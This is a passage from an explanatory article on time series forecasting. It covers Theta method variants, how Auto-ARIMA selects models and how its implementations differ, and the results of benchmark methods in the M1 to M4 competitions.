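| Monthly | 13.85% | 13.87% |
| Other | 4.41% | 4.92% |

SES with half the slope as drift gives nearly the same monthly results as the winning entry, but its other results differ more.

The inventors argue more broadly that Theta is a framework with many possible settings. Petropoulos, in *Reflections from the Next Generation of Forecasters*, calls the standard choices ad hoc and lists alternatives, including different seasonal adjustments, more theta lines, other ways of extrapolating the lines and unequal weights. Nikolopoulos and Thomakos take this view in a 2019 book. An extract on the bookseller Schweitzer Online's site describes Hyndman and Billah's article as "not doing justice to the method", but credits them with keeping interest in Theta alive.

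*Forecasting* (2020) describes a more general version of the Theta method, in which any trend function can replace the regression line. It notes that even the forecast of an AR(1) model is then a theta forecast. An AR(1) model predicts that a series will move a fixed fraction of the way back to its mean. If the trend function is the mean, μ, a theta line becomes θy + (1 − θ)μ, which is the AR(1) forecast.

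This kind of generality is little evidence of accuracy, because a framework that includes many methods includes poor ones too. It also doesn't change the benchmark researchers usually run. The R function thetaf, which Zaborowski and colleagues used, follows Hyndman and Billah's formula.

### Choosing theta from the data

The simplest extensions keep the theta lines and change their weights. If the regression line gets 55% of the weight and the θ = 2 line 45%, their combination is 90% data and 10% regression line. Unequal weights therefore pull the series towards its long-term trend or push it away.

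In *Optimizing Theta Model for Monthly Data* (2013), Petropoulos and Nikolopoulos chose the theta lines' weights separately for each monthly M3 series. Allowing the weights to vary between 45% and 55% cut the sMAPE from 13.85% to 13.65%, but a range of 30% to 70% raised it to 14.00%. A third theta line improved accuracy when it had a weight of 10% but reduced it when all three lines had equal weights.

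Combining their best adjustments reduced the monthly error to 13.57%. They had tuned the adjustments on those same series, so they also tested the combination on more than 20,000 others. There, its error was lower than the original Theta's on monthly data (6.12% versus 6.30%) but higher overall (9.77% versus 9.64%).

Fiorucci and colleagues instead keep the regression line and estimate θ for the other line from the data. They weight the regression line by 1 − 1/θ and the other line by 1/θ, so that the weighted lines still add up to the original series. The same algebra as before then gives SES with a drift of (1 − 1/θ) × B, so θ determines how much of the slope is kept. The table uses the earlier example, with a level of 100, a slope of 4 and an α of 0.5.

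| θ | Share of slope kept | Forecast three steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (SES) | 100 |
| 1.5 | One third | 105.3 |
| 2 | Half (standard Theta) | 108 |
| 4 | Three quarters | 112 |
| Very large | Nearly all | Nearly 116 |

Their optimised model estimates θ together with α and the starting level by minimising squared one-step errors. A second version, the dynamic model, also recalculates the regression line in every period from the data available up to then. A single line fitted to the whole history uses later observations to "forecast" earlier ones, which can distort the choice of θ. The dynamic model keeps updating the line as it forecasts, treating its own forecasts as data, so its forecasts need not form a straight line.

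| Version, on all M3 series | sMAPE | MASE |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: θ = 2, one regression line | 13.05% | 1.16 |
| Optimised θ, one regression line | 13.21% | 1.14 |
| θ = 2, updated regression line | 13.04% | 1.16 |
| Optimised θ, updated regression line | 12.90% | 1.12 |

Only the two changes together improved on the standard recipe by both measures. The gains came mostly from series with a trend. In the yearly data, optimising θ in the dynamic model cut the MASE by 10.2% on series with a trend but raised it by 0.6% on those without one.

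The chosen value of θ was above 2 for 42% of all M3 series, and the MASE for those series fell by 7.6% on average. For the other 58%, the MASE rose by 0.1%. Keeping half the slope is therefore about as good as using a fitted share for most series, but half is too little for a large minority.

### Curved trends and multiplicative growth

A straight regression line fits poorly if growth is speeding up or slowing down, so Spiliotis and colleagues (2019) replace it with an exponential, logarithmic, inverse or power curve. If an exponential curve starts at 100 and grows by 4% per period, it gains 102.6 over 18 periods, and Theta at θ = 2 adds half of that, or 51.3. With a straight line that rises by 4 per period, it would add 36. A logarithmic curve has the opposite effect because its growth slows.

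They argue that adding a drift to a level forecast can't replace the theta framework in these cases. They are right that a constant drift wouldn't work, because a curve's growth changes from period to period. But the derivation from SES still holds if a curve replaces the line. The forecast is then SES plus half the amount by which SES would under-forecast the curve, which is hardly more complicated than the forecast with a line.

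On M3, the exponential curve reduced the average sMAPE from 12.81% to 12.68%, and the other three curves increased it. Yet the inverse curve, the worst on average, was the most accurate of the six versions tested (the five trend shapes and their average) on 28% of the series, compared with 19% for the straight line. Forecasters would gain from curves if they could tell in advance which one suits a series, but these percentages were calculated after the actual values were known.

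Spiliotis, Assimakopoulos and Makridakis (2020) try to make that choice automatically in *Generalizing the Theta method for automatic forecasting*. Their algorithm considers straight and curved trends, adjusts the slope, and either adds the trend to the level or multiplies the two. In the multiplicative form, growth is proportional to the level, so a trend of 4% adds 4 units at a level of 100 and 8 at a level of 200. According to the *AutoTheta* page on GitHub, which describes the R code, the slope adjustment can damp or expand the forecasts, and the program selects one model for each series using simple validation criteria.

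In tests on the M1, M3 and M4 series, the algorithm produced more accurate point forecasts and prediction intervals than the classic Theta method. It also beat other well-known methods on yearly series.

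## How does Auto-ARIMA choose a model without an analyst?

Damped, Comb and Theta each have a fixed form, with only a few parameters estimated from the data. Auto-ARIMA also uses the data to choose the form, from a family of several hundred models. ARIMA stands for autoregressive integrated moving average, where "integrated" refers to differencing.

### The three parts of an ARIMA model

An autoregressive model of order p predicts a series from its own last p values:

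yₜ = c + a₁yₜ₋₁ + a₂yₜ₋₂ + … + aₚyₜ₋ₚ + eₜ

Here c is a constant and e is the error, the part of each observation that the model could not predict. With p = 1, c = 20 and a₁ = 0.8, the series has a mean of 100. After an observation of 110, the next three forecasts are 108, 106.4 and 105.1, each closing a fifth of the remaining gap to the mean.

A moving-average model of order q uses the last q errors instead:

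yₜ = c + eₜ + f₁eₜ₋₁ + f₂eₜ₋₂ + …

With q = 1, c = 100 and f₁ = 0.5, an error of 10 in the latest period raises the next forecast to 105 and leaves all later ones at 100. This moving-average term is unrelated to the moving average used in seasonal adjustment.

Both parts suit a stationary series, one that keeps fluctuating around the same mean in the same way. Many economic series wander instead, and differencing deals with that by replacing each value with the change since the last one:

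y′ₜ = yₜ − yₜ₋₁

The software forecasts the changes and adds them to the last observation. ARIMA(p, d, q) is a model with p past values, d rounds of differencing and q past errors. ARIMA(0,1,0) without a constant is the naive forecast, and with a constant it adds the same drift each period. Textbooks usually write the coefficients a and f as φ and θ, which have other meanings in Damped and Theta.

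### Seasonal ARIMA

A seasonal model repeats the three parts at lags of whole seasons. It is written ARIMA(p, d, q)(P, D, Q)ₘ, where m is the number of periods in a season and D is the number of seasonal differences, yₜ − yₜ₋ₘ.

The simplest case is ARIMA(0,0,0)(0,1,0)₄, which is the seasonal naive forecast for quarterly data. Adding a constant lets the forecast grow by a fixed amount each year. The invented shop's sales rose by an average of 10 from one year to the next, so the model with a constant forecasts 106, 130, 166 and 118 for year 4. Its average error is 1.5, between Damped's 1 and Comb's 2. Most of the error comes from the weak fourth quarter, because the constant adds 10 to every quarter while the shop's growth was proportional to sales.

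Seasonal and ordinary coefficients multiply, which produces an extra term. Write zₜ for the change since the same month a year earlier. ARIMA(1,0,0)(1,1,0)₁₂ without a constant is then

zₜ = a zₜ₋₁ + A zₜ₋₁₂ − aA zₜ₋₁₃ + eₜ

Suppose a is 0.6 and A is −0.4, and sales last month were 20 higher than in the same month a year earlier. One year ago, the year-on-year change was 10 for the month we want to forecast and 5 for the month before it. The forecast change is 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 + 0.24 × 5 = 9.2. If sales in the same month last year were 150, the forecast is 159.2. The seasonal pattern in such a model follows recent years, whereas Comb and Theta use fixed seasonal indices.

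### The manual method

George Box and Gwilym Jenkins popularised these models in a 1970 textbook, along with a procedure for choosing one by hand. The analyst plots the series, differences it until it looks stationary, and then studies its autocorrelations, which are the correlations between the series and its own earlier values. In a first-order autoregressive series with a coefficient of 0.7, they decline as 0.7, 0.49, 0.34 and so on. In a first-order moving-average series, they drop to zero after the first lag. The analyst picks orders that match the pattern, estimates the coefficients and checks whether the errors are still correlated. If they are, the analyst repeats the process.

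Real patterns are rarely that clear. With 48 observations, chance alone produces autocorrelations of up to about 0.28 in either direction, so the third value in the declining sequence barely stands out, and two competent analysts can choose different models. In 1979, statisticians argued over whether this work improved forecasts at all. The procedure also doesn't scale. As Hyndman and Khandakar (2008) point out in *Automatic Time Series Forecasting*, a business may have over a thousand product lines to forecast every month and nobody trained to model them.

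Others had automated the choice of ARIMA model before Hyndman and Khandakar. Hannan and Rissanen published a method for stationary series in 1982, and the M3 competition included automatic ARIMA forecasts from two commercial programs, Forecast Pro and Autobox. The commercial algorithms were secret, but Hyndman and Khandakar published theirs in full and released it as auto.arima, a function in the free R package forecast.

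### How many differences?

The algorithm first chooses D and d using statistical tests. It can't choose them with the criterion that later selects p and q, because that criterion measures how well a model fits the data, and differencing changes the data.

To choose d, the algorithm uses the KPSS test, which keeps a running total of the series' deviations from its mean. The total stays small in a stationary series, where positive and negative deviations soon cancel, but becomes large in a random walk, which spends long stretches on one side of its mean. If the test rejects stationarity, the algorithm differences the series and tests again, until the result is no longer significant.

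Better-known tests such as Dickey-Fuller assume the opposite, that the series needs differencing, and drop that assumption only if the evidence against it is strong. Hyndman and Khandakar avoided these tests because too many differences harm forecasts and widen prediction intervals, though they acknowledge that Hendry held the contrary view.

The 2008 version chose D, the number of seasonal differences (0 or 1), using the Canova-Hansen test of whether the seasonal pattern changes over time. If the pattern was stable, the algorithm took no seasonal difference, however strong the pattern was. In the article's series of visitors to Australia, the busiest month is 1.37 times the trend and the quietest is 0.82 times, yet the algorithm chose D = 0 and used two seasonal autoregressive terms to reproduce the pattern.

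### The stepwise search

With D and d fixed, the default limits of 5 for p and q and 2 for P and Q allow 324 combinations of orders, or 648 models with and without a constant. Fitting them all would take too long, so the algorithm searches among models with neighbouring orders.

1. Fit four starting models: one with p = q = 2 and P = Q = 1, one with no autoregressive or moving-average terms, one with p = P = 1 only, and one with q = Q = 1 only. (For non-seasonal data, drop P and Q.) Keep the best.
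2. Try up to thirteen variations on it. Eight change one of p, q, P and Q by one, two move p and q up or down together, two do the same with P and Q, and one adds or removes the constant.
3. As soon as a variation scores better, make it the current model and return to step 2. Stop when no variation does.

The algorithm includes a constant only if the total number of differences, d + D, is below 2. With no differencing, the constant sets the mean, and with one difference it gives a straight-line trend. With two, it would give a quadratic trend, which eventually gets steeper and steeper.

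The score is an information criterion. The original article used Akaike's (AIC), and current versions default to a corrected form, AICc:

AICc = −2 log L + 2K + 2K(K + 1)/(n − K − 1)

L is the likelihood, which measures how probable the fitted model makes the observed data. K is the number of estimated parameters, including the error variance, and n is the number of observations left after differencing. A lower score is better. Extra parameters always improve the fit to past data, so the second and third terms penalise them. The third term, the correction, matters when data are scarce. A model with eight parameters has a total penalty of 16.8 when n is 200 and 21.3 when n is 36.

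The algorithm also guards against bad fits. It rejects a model if numerical estimation fails, on the grounds that a model that is hard to fit is probably a poor one. It also rejects models that are close to unstable, which for a single autoregressive term means a coefficient above 0.999 in absolute value. The starting model without any such terms always passes, so the algorithm always has a model to forecast with.

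### An example search

This example uses an invented series of 48 monthly observations, for which the tests give D = 1 and d = 0. Seasonal differencing leaves 36 year-on-year changes. The search uses the 2008 list of neighbouring models and compares them by AICc. The likelihoods below are also invented, but the penalties follow from the AICc formula.

| Model | Constant | K | −2 log L | AICc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
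| *Starting models* | | | | |
| (2,0,2)(1,1,1) | yes | 8 | 190.5 | 211.8 |
| (0,0,0)(0,1,0) | yes | 2 | 214.0 | 218.4 |
| (1,0,0)(1,1,0) | yes | 4 | 196.0 | **205.3** |
| (0,0,1)(0,1,1) | yes | 4 | 201.0 | 210.3 |
| *Neighbours of (1,0,0)(1,1,0)* | | | | |
| (0,0,0)(1,1,0) | yes | 3 | 206.0 | 212.8 |
| (2,0,0)(1,1,0) | yes | 5 | 195.4 | 207.4 |
| (1,0,1)(1,1,0) | yes | 5 | 195.2 | 207.2 |
| (1,0,0)(0,1,0) | yes | 3 | 200.9 | 207.7 |
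| (1,0,0)(2,1,0) | yes | 5 | 195.7 | 207.7 |
| (1,0,0)(1,1,1) | yes | 5 | 194.6 | 206.6 |
| (2,0,1)(1,1,0) | yes | 6 | 194.8 | 209.7 |
| (1,0,0)(2,1,1) | yes | 6 | 194.5 | 209.4 |
| (1,0,0)(1,1,0) | no | 3 | 196.9 | **203.7** |

The largest starting model fits best but is not chosen, because its four extra parameters improve the fit by 5.5 and raise the penalty by 12. Only nine of the thirteen variations are possible here, since q and Q are already zero and cannot go lower. The last variation drops the constant. It fits slightly worse but has a lower AICc, so it becomes the current model.

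Its neighbours include eight untried models. Suppose the best of these is (1,0,0)(1,1,1) without a constant, at 204.7. The search then ends after trying 21 models and selects (1,0,0)(1,1,0), which produced the forecast of 159.2 above.

The stepwise search may leave a better model untried. Suppose (1,0,0)(0,1,1) without a constant would score 202.6. Reaching it takes two moves, lowering P and raising Q, and both halfway models score worse than 203.7. The textbook section *8.7 ARIMA modelling in R* notes that the stepwise search can miss the minimum in this way and that a wider search is available. However, a gap of 1.1 is small, and models this close often give similar forecasts.

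### One name, several algorithms

The R function for Auto-ARIMA has changed repeatedly, and other packages have their own versions, but papers often report a baseline as "Auto-ARIMA" without saying which version they used. The table compares two older versions of the R function with a recent one and with StatsForecast, a Python package from the company Nixtla.

| Version | Criterion | How it chooses D | When it approximates the likelihood |
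|---|---|---|---|
| R, early | AIC | Canova-Hansen test | Over 100 observations or a season over 12 periods |
| R, later | AICc | OCSB test | Same |
| R, 8.23 | AICc | Seasonal strength | Over 150 observations or a season over 12 periods |
| StatsForecast | AICc | Seasonal strength | Never |

The older settings come from manual pages on RDocumentation, and the recent R settings come from R Documentation's *Fit best ARIMA model to univariate time series*. OCSB is another test for seasonal differencing. According to the release notes in CRAN's *forecast 8.24.0*, version 8.3 replaced the tests with seasonal strength, which measures how much of the variation left after removing the trend is seasonal. Version 8.5 then changed the stepwise search.

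The approximation replaces the exact likelihood with a faster calculation during the search, and only the selected model is fitted in full. By default, R uses the approximation for more than half of M4's monthly series, because their median length is 202 observations, while StatsForecast uses it for none.

The two packages otherwise share their limits on the orders, the KPSS test and a cap of 94 models per search (Nixtla, *module statsforecast.arima*). Both also limit p + q + P + Q to 5, but only when the user turns off the stepwise search. The worked example in Nixtla's *AutoARIMA Model*, for instance, selects ARIMA(4,0,3)(0,1,1)₁₂ for monthly candy production, a total of 8. *Foundation or Formula* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026), which otherwise reports its settings with unusual care, lists the limit as a setting of its stepwise search, where it has no effect.

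Other differences can change a forecast without any sign of it in a results table:

- StatsForecast assumes a season length of 1 unless told otherwise, so a user who forgets to enter 12 gets a non-seasonal model for monthly data.
- Version 2.0.0 of StatsForecast began to allow means and drifts by default, a change that the release notes on Ecosyste.ms mark as breaking. The same script can therefore produce a trend in one version and none in another.
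- AutoGluon, a machine learning toolkit that calls StatsForecast, turns the approximation back on.
- aeon's *AutoARIMA*, in another Python toolkit, searches only up to p = 3 and q = 2 but allows three differences.

Some baselines cite the 2008 algorithm but use little of it. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy* (2026) compares language models with an "auto-ARIMA" that takes d from a published list of standard transformations for each economic indicator. This baseline then fits all 52 combinations of p from 0 to 12 and q from 0 to 3 and keeps the one with the lowest AIC. The procedure is reasonable for familiar indicators, but it has no tests, stepwise search or seasonal terms.

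A comparison by Nixtla, which develops StatsForecast, suggests that Auto-ARIMA's accuracy can depend substantially on the implementation. On M4's daily series, StatsForecast had a MASE of 3.26, the Python package pmdarima 3.35 and R's auto.arima 4.46, 37% above StatsForecast. On hourly and weekly series, R's error was about 10% higher. The figures don't separate the effects of settings from those of code. When Ebrahim and colleagues refitted their simulated seasonal series in R, the two packages agreed closely wherever both chose seasonal models, apart from one failure in exponential smoothing. Still, a new method could beat one implementation of Auto-ARIMA by a wide margin and lose to another. Readers can identify the baseline only if a paper gives the package and version, the season length, and any changes to the search or the approximation.

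### Exponential smoothing as ARIMA

Some of the models in this search are old acquaintances. In SES, each observation equals the previous level plus an error, and the level then moves by α times that error:

yₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ + eₜ and ℓₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ + α eₜ

Subtracting the first equation for period t − 1 from the same equation for period t removes the level:

yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = eₜ − (1 − α) eₜ₋₁

Simple exponential smoothing (SES) is equivalent to ARIMA(0,1,1) with a moving-average coefficient of f₁ = −(1 − α), so an α of 0.3 corresponds to an f₁ of −0.7. Adding a constant gives SES with drift, which can also produce Theta's forecasts for seasonally adjusted data.

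The same substitution works for the trend methods. The coefficients in the table are for α = β = 0.5 and a damping factor of 0.9.

| Method | ARIMA model | Autoregressive coefficient | Moving-average coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| SES | (0,1,1) | none | −0.5 |
| Holt | (0,2,2) | none | −1.25, 0.5 |
| Damped | (1,1,2) | 0.9 | −1.175, 0.45 |

Damped's autoregressive coefficient is the damping factor itself.

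ARIMA versions of smoothing methods can have parameters outside the usual smoothing range. For US bond yields, Hyndman and Khandakar's algorithm chose ARIMA(0,1,1) with a coefficient of +0.322, which is equivalent to SES with an α of 1.322, above the usual limit of 1. If the forecast was 5.0% and the actual yield was 5.1%, SES would raise the next forecast to at most 5.1%, while this model would raise it to 5.13%.

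Hyndman and Khandakar call it a myth that ARIMA is more general than exponential smoothing. Only linear smoothing methods have an ARIMA equivalent, so methods that multiply components, such as Holt-Winters with seasonal swings proportional to the level, have none. The multiplicative seasonal adjustment in Comb and Theta also has no exact counterpart in an ARIMA model of the raw data. Taking logarithms first, as the article did for the Australian visitors, comes close because it turns multiplication into addition. Conversely, every exponential smoothing model in their framework is non-stationary, so a series that returns to a fixed mean needs ARIMA.

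### Computing time and wrong choices

Auto-ARIMA may try dozens of candidate models, and each needs its own numerical optimisation. Ebrahim and colleagues timed StatsForecast on 200 seasonal series of 96 observations. Auto-ARIMA took 2.37 seconds per series on one processor core, about 260 times as long as Theta. At those speeds, a dataset of M4's size would take Auto-ARIMA 66 hours and Theta 15 minutes. Running many series in parallel is faster, but the computing time is still a reason for researchers who test on several large datasets to leave Auto-ARIMA out.

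On short series, the greater problem is choosing the wrong orders. With 24 observations from an autoregressive series that has a mean of 100 and a coefficient of 0.7, the standard error of the estimated coefficient is about 0.15. The data are therefore compatible with coefficients from about 0.4 to nearly 1, the value at which the series becomes a random walk. If the last observation is 110, the correct model forecasts 100.1 a year ahead, but if the KPSS test indicates a difference, ARIMA(0,1,0) forecasts 110. SES-based methods don't require this choice because they always start from the recent level. Ebrahim and colleagues estimate that having to select the orders, rather than knowing them, makes forecasts 10% to 14% worse on non-seasonal series of this length.

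Seasonal terms are even harder to identify. Two years of monthly data contain only one year-on-year change for each month, and in the same simulations Auto-ARIMA never chose a seasonal model from a history this short, even though the seasonal period was set to 12.

A larger family of models also gives the algorithm more chances to choose badly. Hyndman and Khandakar report that exponential smoothing did better than ARIMA on M3's seasonal series but worse on the yearly ones. Hyndman tentatively suggested that the extra ARIMA models make selection more uncertain, while the smaller exponential smoothing family already covers nearly all the patterns in business and economic data.

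## How accurate were the benchmarks from M1 to M4?

When analysts still chose every model by hand, forecasters already argued about whether ARIMA models beat simple smoothing. Researchers presented two early tests to the Royal Statistical Society in London in 1974 and 1979, and the hostile reaction to the second led to the M-competitions.

### The dispute of the 1970s

Paul Newbold and Clive Granger compared methods on 106 series in 1974. Box-Jenkins models, which are ARIMA models picked by hand, generally beat exponential smoothing, and averaging the forecasts of different methods improved accuracy further. The finding about averages met resistance, and Hyndman's *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions* quotes a discussant who called combined methods "non-starters". Maurice Priestley argued that combining could help only if the Box-Jenkins model was inadequate, since otherwise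 its forecast would already be optimal. Gwilym Jenkins, who had helped devise the Box-Jenkins procedure, held that "model building is best done by the human brain".

Five years later, Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon presented results for 111 series and many more methods. *Forecasting in social settings* (Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos, 2020) reports that simple exponential smoothing was more accurate than Box-Jenkins in that study, and that a combination was more accurate than the methods in it. Chris Chatfield found it hard to believe that Box-Jenkins, "if properly applied", could do worse than so many simple methods. He suspected that the result was due to the analysts' skill, because Makridakis and Hibon were more comfortable with simple procedures. Priestley warned against reading too much into the results, since a method's accuracy depends on the model that the series follows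 and on the analyst's ability to identify it.

Priestley's argument holds if the analyst has found the true model and the series keeps following it. But suppose a series has grown by 4 a month and the analyst's model captures that growth exactly. If growth stops at the forecast origin, the model's forecast is 48 too high after a year, and the naive forecast is exactly right. Chatfield's objection is harder to test, because any poor Box-Jenkins forecast can be blamed on misuse of the method. The fairest answer is to let specialists run the methods they know best.

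### M1: specialists run their own methods

M1 compared 24 methods, nine of them variations on the other 15, on 1,001 series. *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods* (Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues, 1982) reports that Box-Jenkins took the most work, averaging more than an hour per series. Forecasting all 1,001 series would have taken over 1,000 hours, so the organisers let some participants forecast only every ninth series, 111 in total. M1's evidence on Box-Jenkins, and on the methods of Lewandowski and Parzen, therefore comes from a sample no larger than the one used in 1979.

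The University of Nicosia's *M1 competition* page lists four conclusions:

1. Complex methods are not necessarily more accurate than simple ones.
2. The ranking of methods depends on the accuracy measure.
3. A combination of methods is on average more accurate than the methods in it.
4. The accuracy of a method depends on the forecasting horizon.

SES on seasonally adjusted data had the lowest mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) of any single method. A simple average of six methods did better than any of the six. The advantage of simple methods depended on the data. SES did poorly on yearly series, which often have strong trends. Box-Jenkins did about as badly, possibly because it extended trends too far. On monthly series, seasonally adjusted SES did relatively better than Box-Jenkins and Holt-Winters. It also did well one or two periods ahead, while Lewandowski's method was best from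 the seventh period on.

The biggest contrast was between series about firms (micro data) and series about whole economies (macro data). Parzen's method, a statistically sophisticated one, had an average error of 18.4% on micro data and 11.2% on macro data. The organisers suggested that sophisticated methods help less when series contain more random noise. However, these figures come from only 33 micro and 35 macro series, and Lewandowski's method had a lower error on micro data (13.7%) than on macro data (18.2%).

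The organisers had also changed the starting values for the smoothing methods, following suggestions from the 1979 discussion and private letters. The new values caused much of Holt's large error, making this simple method look less accurate than it was.

Newbold objected in 1983 to using a single competition to settle such a complex issue. M1's results support this objection, since the ranking of methods changed with the measure, the horizon and the type of data. The 1982 paper also left much of the interpretation open. Makridakis (1983), in *Commentary on the Makridakis Time Series Competition (M-Competition)*, attributes this mainly to its authors' difficulty in agreeing, as many of them had a vested interest in particular methods.

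None of today's four benchmarks took part in M1, because even the oldest of them, Damped, dates from 1985.

### M2: experts with inside information

M2, published in 1993, had only 29 series, but the forecasters knew what each series measured and could use judgment and any information they could find. Makridakis and colleagues cite M2 as further evidence that smoothing beats ARIMA and that combining helps, and as evidence that unaided human judgment can be as good as the best statistical methods from M1. But 29 series are too few to separate methods whose errors differ by a few percent. M2 attracted the least attention of the competitions. In *On the M4.0 forecasting competition*, Nikolopoulos, Thomakos and colleagues (2020) count 288 citations of the M2 paper and 1,360 of the M1 paper.

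### M3: Theta wins

Makridakis and Hibon called M3 "a final attempt by the authors to settle the accuracy issue". It had 3,003 series, some of them very short, with a minimum of 14 observations for yearly series and 48 for monthly ones, according to the University of Nicosia's *M3 competition* page. The table shows the published average sMAPE for four methods and for ForecastPro, a commercial program that chooses between exponential smoothing and ARIMA models. The "other" series have no seasonal period.

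| Method | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta | 16.9% | 9.0% | 13.9% | 4.4% | 13.0% |
| ForecastPro | 17.1% | 9.8% | 13.9% | 4.6% | 13.2% |
| Comb | 17.1% | 9.2% | 14.5% | 4.6% | 13.5% |
| Damped | 17.2% | 9.3% | 14.6% | 4.6% | 13.6% |
| Automatic Box-Jenkins | 17.7% | 10.3% | 14.8% | 5.1% | 14.0% |

The last column averages over individual forecasts. Each of the 1,428 monthly series needs 18 forecasts, so monthly data make up 69% of the total. Theta's lead over Comb comes almost entirely from the monthly series. Its much smaller lead over ForecastPro comes mostly from the quarterly series, where Theta's inventors used special settings instead of the standard recipe. The standard recipe scores about 13.1% overall, so it would still have beaten ForecastPro, but by only 0.1 percentage points.

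The automatic Box-Jenkins forecasts came from ForecastPro too, with its choice restricted to ARIMA models. Comparing the two entries shows the effect of allowing exponential smoothing as well, which cut the error from 14.0% to 13.2%. This Box-Jenkins entry is older than Hyndman and Khandakar's algorithm, so its score doesn't measure the Auto-ARIMA that researchers use today. (Hyndman later rescored the M3 entries and got slightly lower errors.)

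Makridakis and Hibon concluded that M3 confirmed the earlier findings about simple methods. Hyndman points out that neither of the top two methods, Theta and ForecastPro, looked simple at the time. ForecastPro's selection procedure is not simple, and Theta's inventors described it in a way that hid its simplicity. In 2000, the stronger evidence for simple methods was that Comb and Damped both beat the automatic Box-Jenkins entry on every type of series.

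M3 had only one neural network entry, and it did relatively poorly. To attract more, Sven Crone organised a follow-up in 2006 called NN3, using 111 of M3's monthly series. Researchers submitted over 60 algorithms, but according to Hyndman none outperformed the original M3 contestants. He blames the shortage of data, since even the longest series had only 126 observations. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos later compared methods on 1,045 of the longer monthly M3 series, and the most accurate machine learning method was less accurate than the least accurate statistical one.

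### M4: five methods within about 1%

M4 ran from January to May 2018. *A Multi-Factor Analysis of Forecasting Methods* (Agathangelou, Trihinas and Katakis, 2020) reports that the organisers drew its 100,000 series at random from a database of 900,000. The organisers also ran twelve methods themselves. Ten were benchmarks: the naive, seasonal naive and Naive2 forecasts, SES, Holt, Damped, Comb, Theta and two basic neural networks. The other two, ETS (automatic selection among exponential smoothing models) and Auto-ARIMA, served as "standards for comparison". The table gives their published scores and the winner's.

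| Method | Role in M4 | OWA | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyl's hybrid | Submission | 0.821 | 1 |
| Theta | Benchmark | 0.897 | 18 |
| Comb | Benchmark | 0.898 | 19 |
| Auto-ARIMA | Standard for comparison | 0.903 | 20 |
| Damped | Benchmark | 0.907 | 21 |
| ETS | Standard for comparison | 0.908 | 22 |
| Holt | Benchmark | 0.971 | 30 |

Theta, Comb, Auto-ARIMA, Damped and ETS all beat Naive2 by 9% to 10%, and the gap between the best and worst of them is 1.2%. Damping accounts for most of the improvement over Holt, lowering the OWA from 0.971 to 0.907. ETS could automatically choose a different smoothing model for each series, but it scored no better than applying Damped to all of them.

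The methods differed far more in computing time than in accuracy. Nikolopoulos and colleagues report that forecasting all 100,000 series on an eight-core cloud server took 12.7 minutes with Theta, nearly 15 hours with ETS and over 50 hours with Auto-ARIMA.

The ranking of these five methods is uncertain because new implementations change the scores by more than the gaps between methods. *Forecasting with sktime* (2020) used Python to replicate all the M4 reference methods except ETS. The naive forecasts matched the published ones, apart from rounding. On yearly series, however, the sMAPE was about 1.6% higher than published for Comb and Damped, and 1.5% lower for Theta. On quarterly series, it was 4.6% higher for Auto-ARIMA. (These are relative changes, so a 4.6% rise takes an error of 10% to 10.46%.) The paper suggests software bugs and differences between optimisation routines as possible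 causes.

The scores also depend on which series are used. When Ebrahim and colleagues scored a sample of M4's monthly series in 2026, Comb had an OWA of 0.911 and Theta 0.926. Scores on the sample differed from the published scores for the full monthly set by up to 0.03.

Theta's narrow lead also depends on using the mean error rather than the median. The *Monash Time Series Forecasting Archive* (2021), a collection of datasets with baseline results, gives the mean and median sMAPE of three of the methods on M4.

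| Series | Theta, mean | ETS, mean | ARIMA, mean | Theta, median | ETS, median | ARIMA, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 14.6% | 15.4% | 16.0% | 9.2% | 9.0% | 10.2% |
| Quarterly | 10.3% | 10.3% | 10.5% | 6.1% | 5.6% | 5.8% |
| Monthly | 13.0% | 13.5% | 13.1% | 7.2% | 7.0% | 7.1% |

Theta has the lowest or nearly the lowest mean error on all three types of series. ETS has the lowest median error on all three, while Theta has the highest on quarterly and monthly data. This suggests that ETS is more accurate on a typical series but makes very large errors more often, which fits the earlier evidence that halving the slope helps Theta mainly by preventing such errors.

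### Which entries beat the benchmarks?

Seventeen submissions matched or beat Comb, and 33 of the 50 did not. (The count varies slightly between accounts. SAS's *M4 forecasting competition results and commentary* (2020) puts the number of competitors at 49, which together with the organisers' twelve methods makes the 61 in the full M4 paper.)

Twelve of the 17 were combinations of mostly statistical methods, including a weighted average in second place and a median in sixth. The best purely statistical model was a modified Theta by Legaki and Koutsouri, which came eighth with an OWA 4.1% below Comb's. ForecastPro finished just behind Theta in M3 but beat it and all the other benchmarks in M4.

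The six pure machine learning entries ranked between 23rd and 57th out of 60. Makridakis and colleagues reported in 2018 that none of them beat Comb and only one beat Naive2. The best ranked immediately below ETS, close to the classical methods, but the others were far behind.

The organisers' two neural networks are weaker evidence about machine learning than these six entries. In the *Forecasting with sktime* replication, the basic feed-forward network had an sMAPE 28% lower than the published value on monthly series and 62% lower on daily ones. The recurrent network, which reads a series step by step, improved by 9% to 33%, depending on the type of series. A new neural method that beats the published scores of these two networks may therefore be no more accurate than an ordinary network with a better implementation.

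Slawek Smyl of Uber won M4 with a method that combined a neural network with exponential smoothing. His entry had an sMAPE 9.4% lower than Comb's and an OWA 8.6% lower. The runner-up's OWA was 6.7% lower than Comb's, and the tenth-placed entry's was 3.2% lower.

### How the winning hybrid works

Comb and Theta use fixed seasonal indices and estimate the trend from one series at a time. *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks* (Smyl, 2020) describes a method that still smooths each series separately but learns about trends from thousands of series together.

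For a series with one seasonal cycle of m periods, the smoothing part has two equations:

ℓₜ = α yₜ/sₜ + (1 − α) ℓₜ₋₁

sₜ₊ₘ = β yₜ/ℓₜ + (1 − β) sₜ

The first equation applies SES to data divided by a seasonal index, s. The second updates that index each time its season recurs, so the seasonal pattern can change over time. Each series has its own α, β and starting indices. There is no trend equation because the network supplies the trend.

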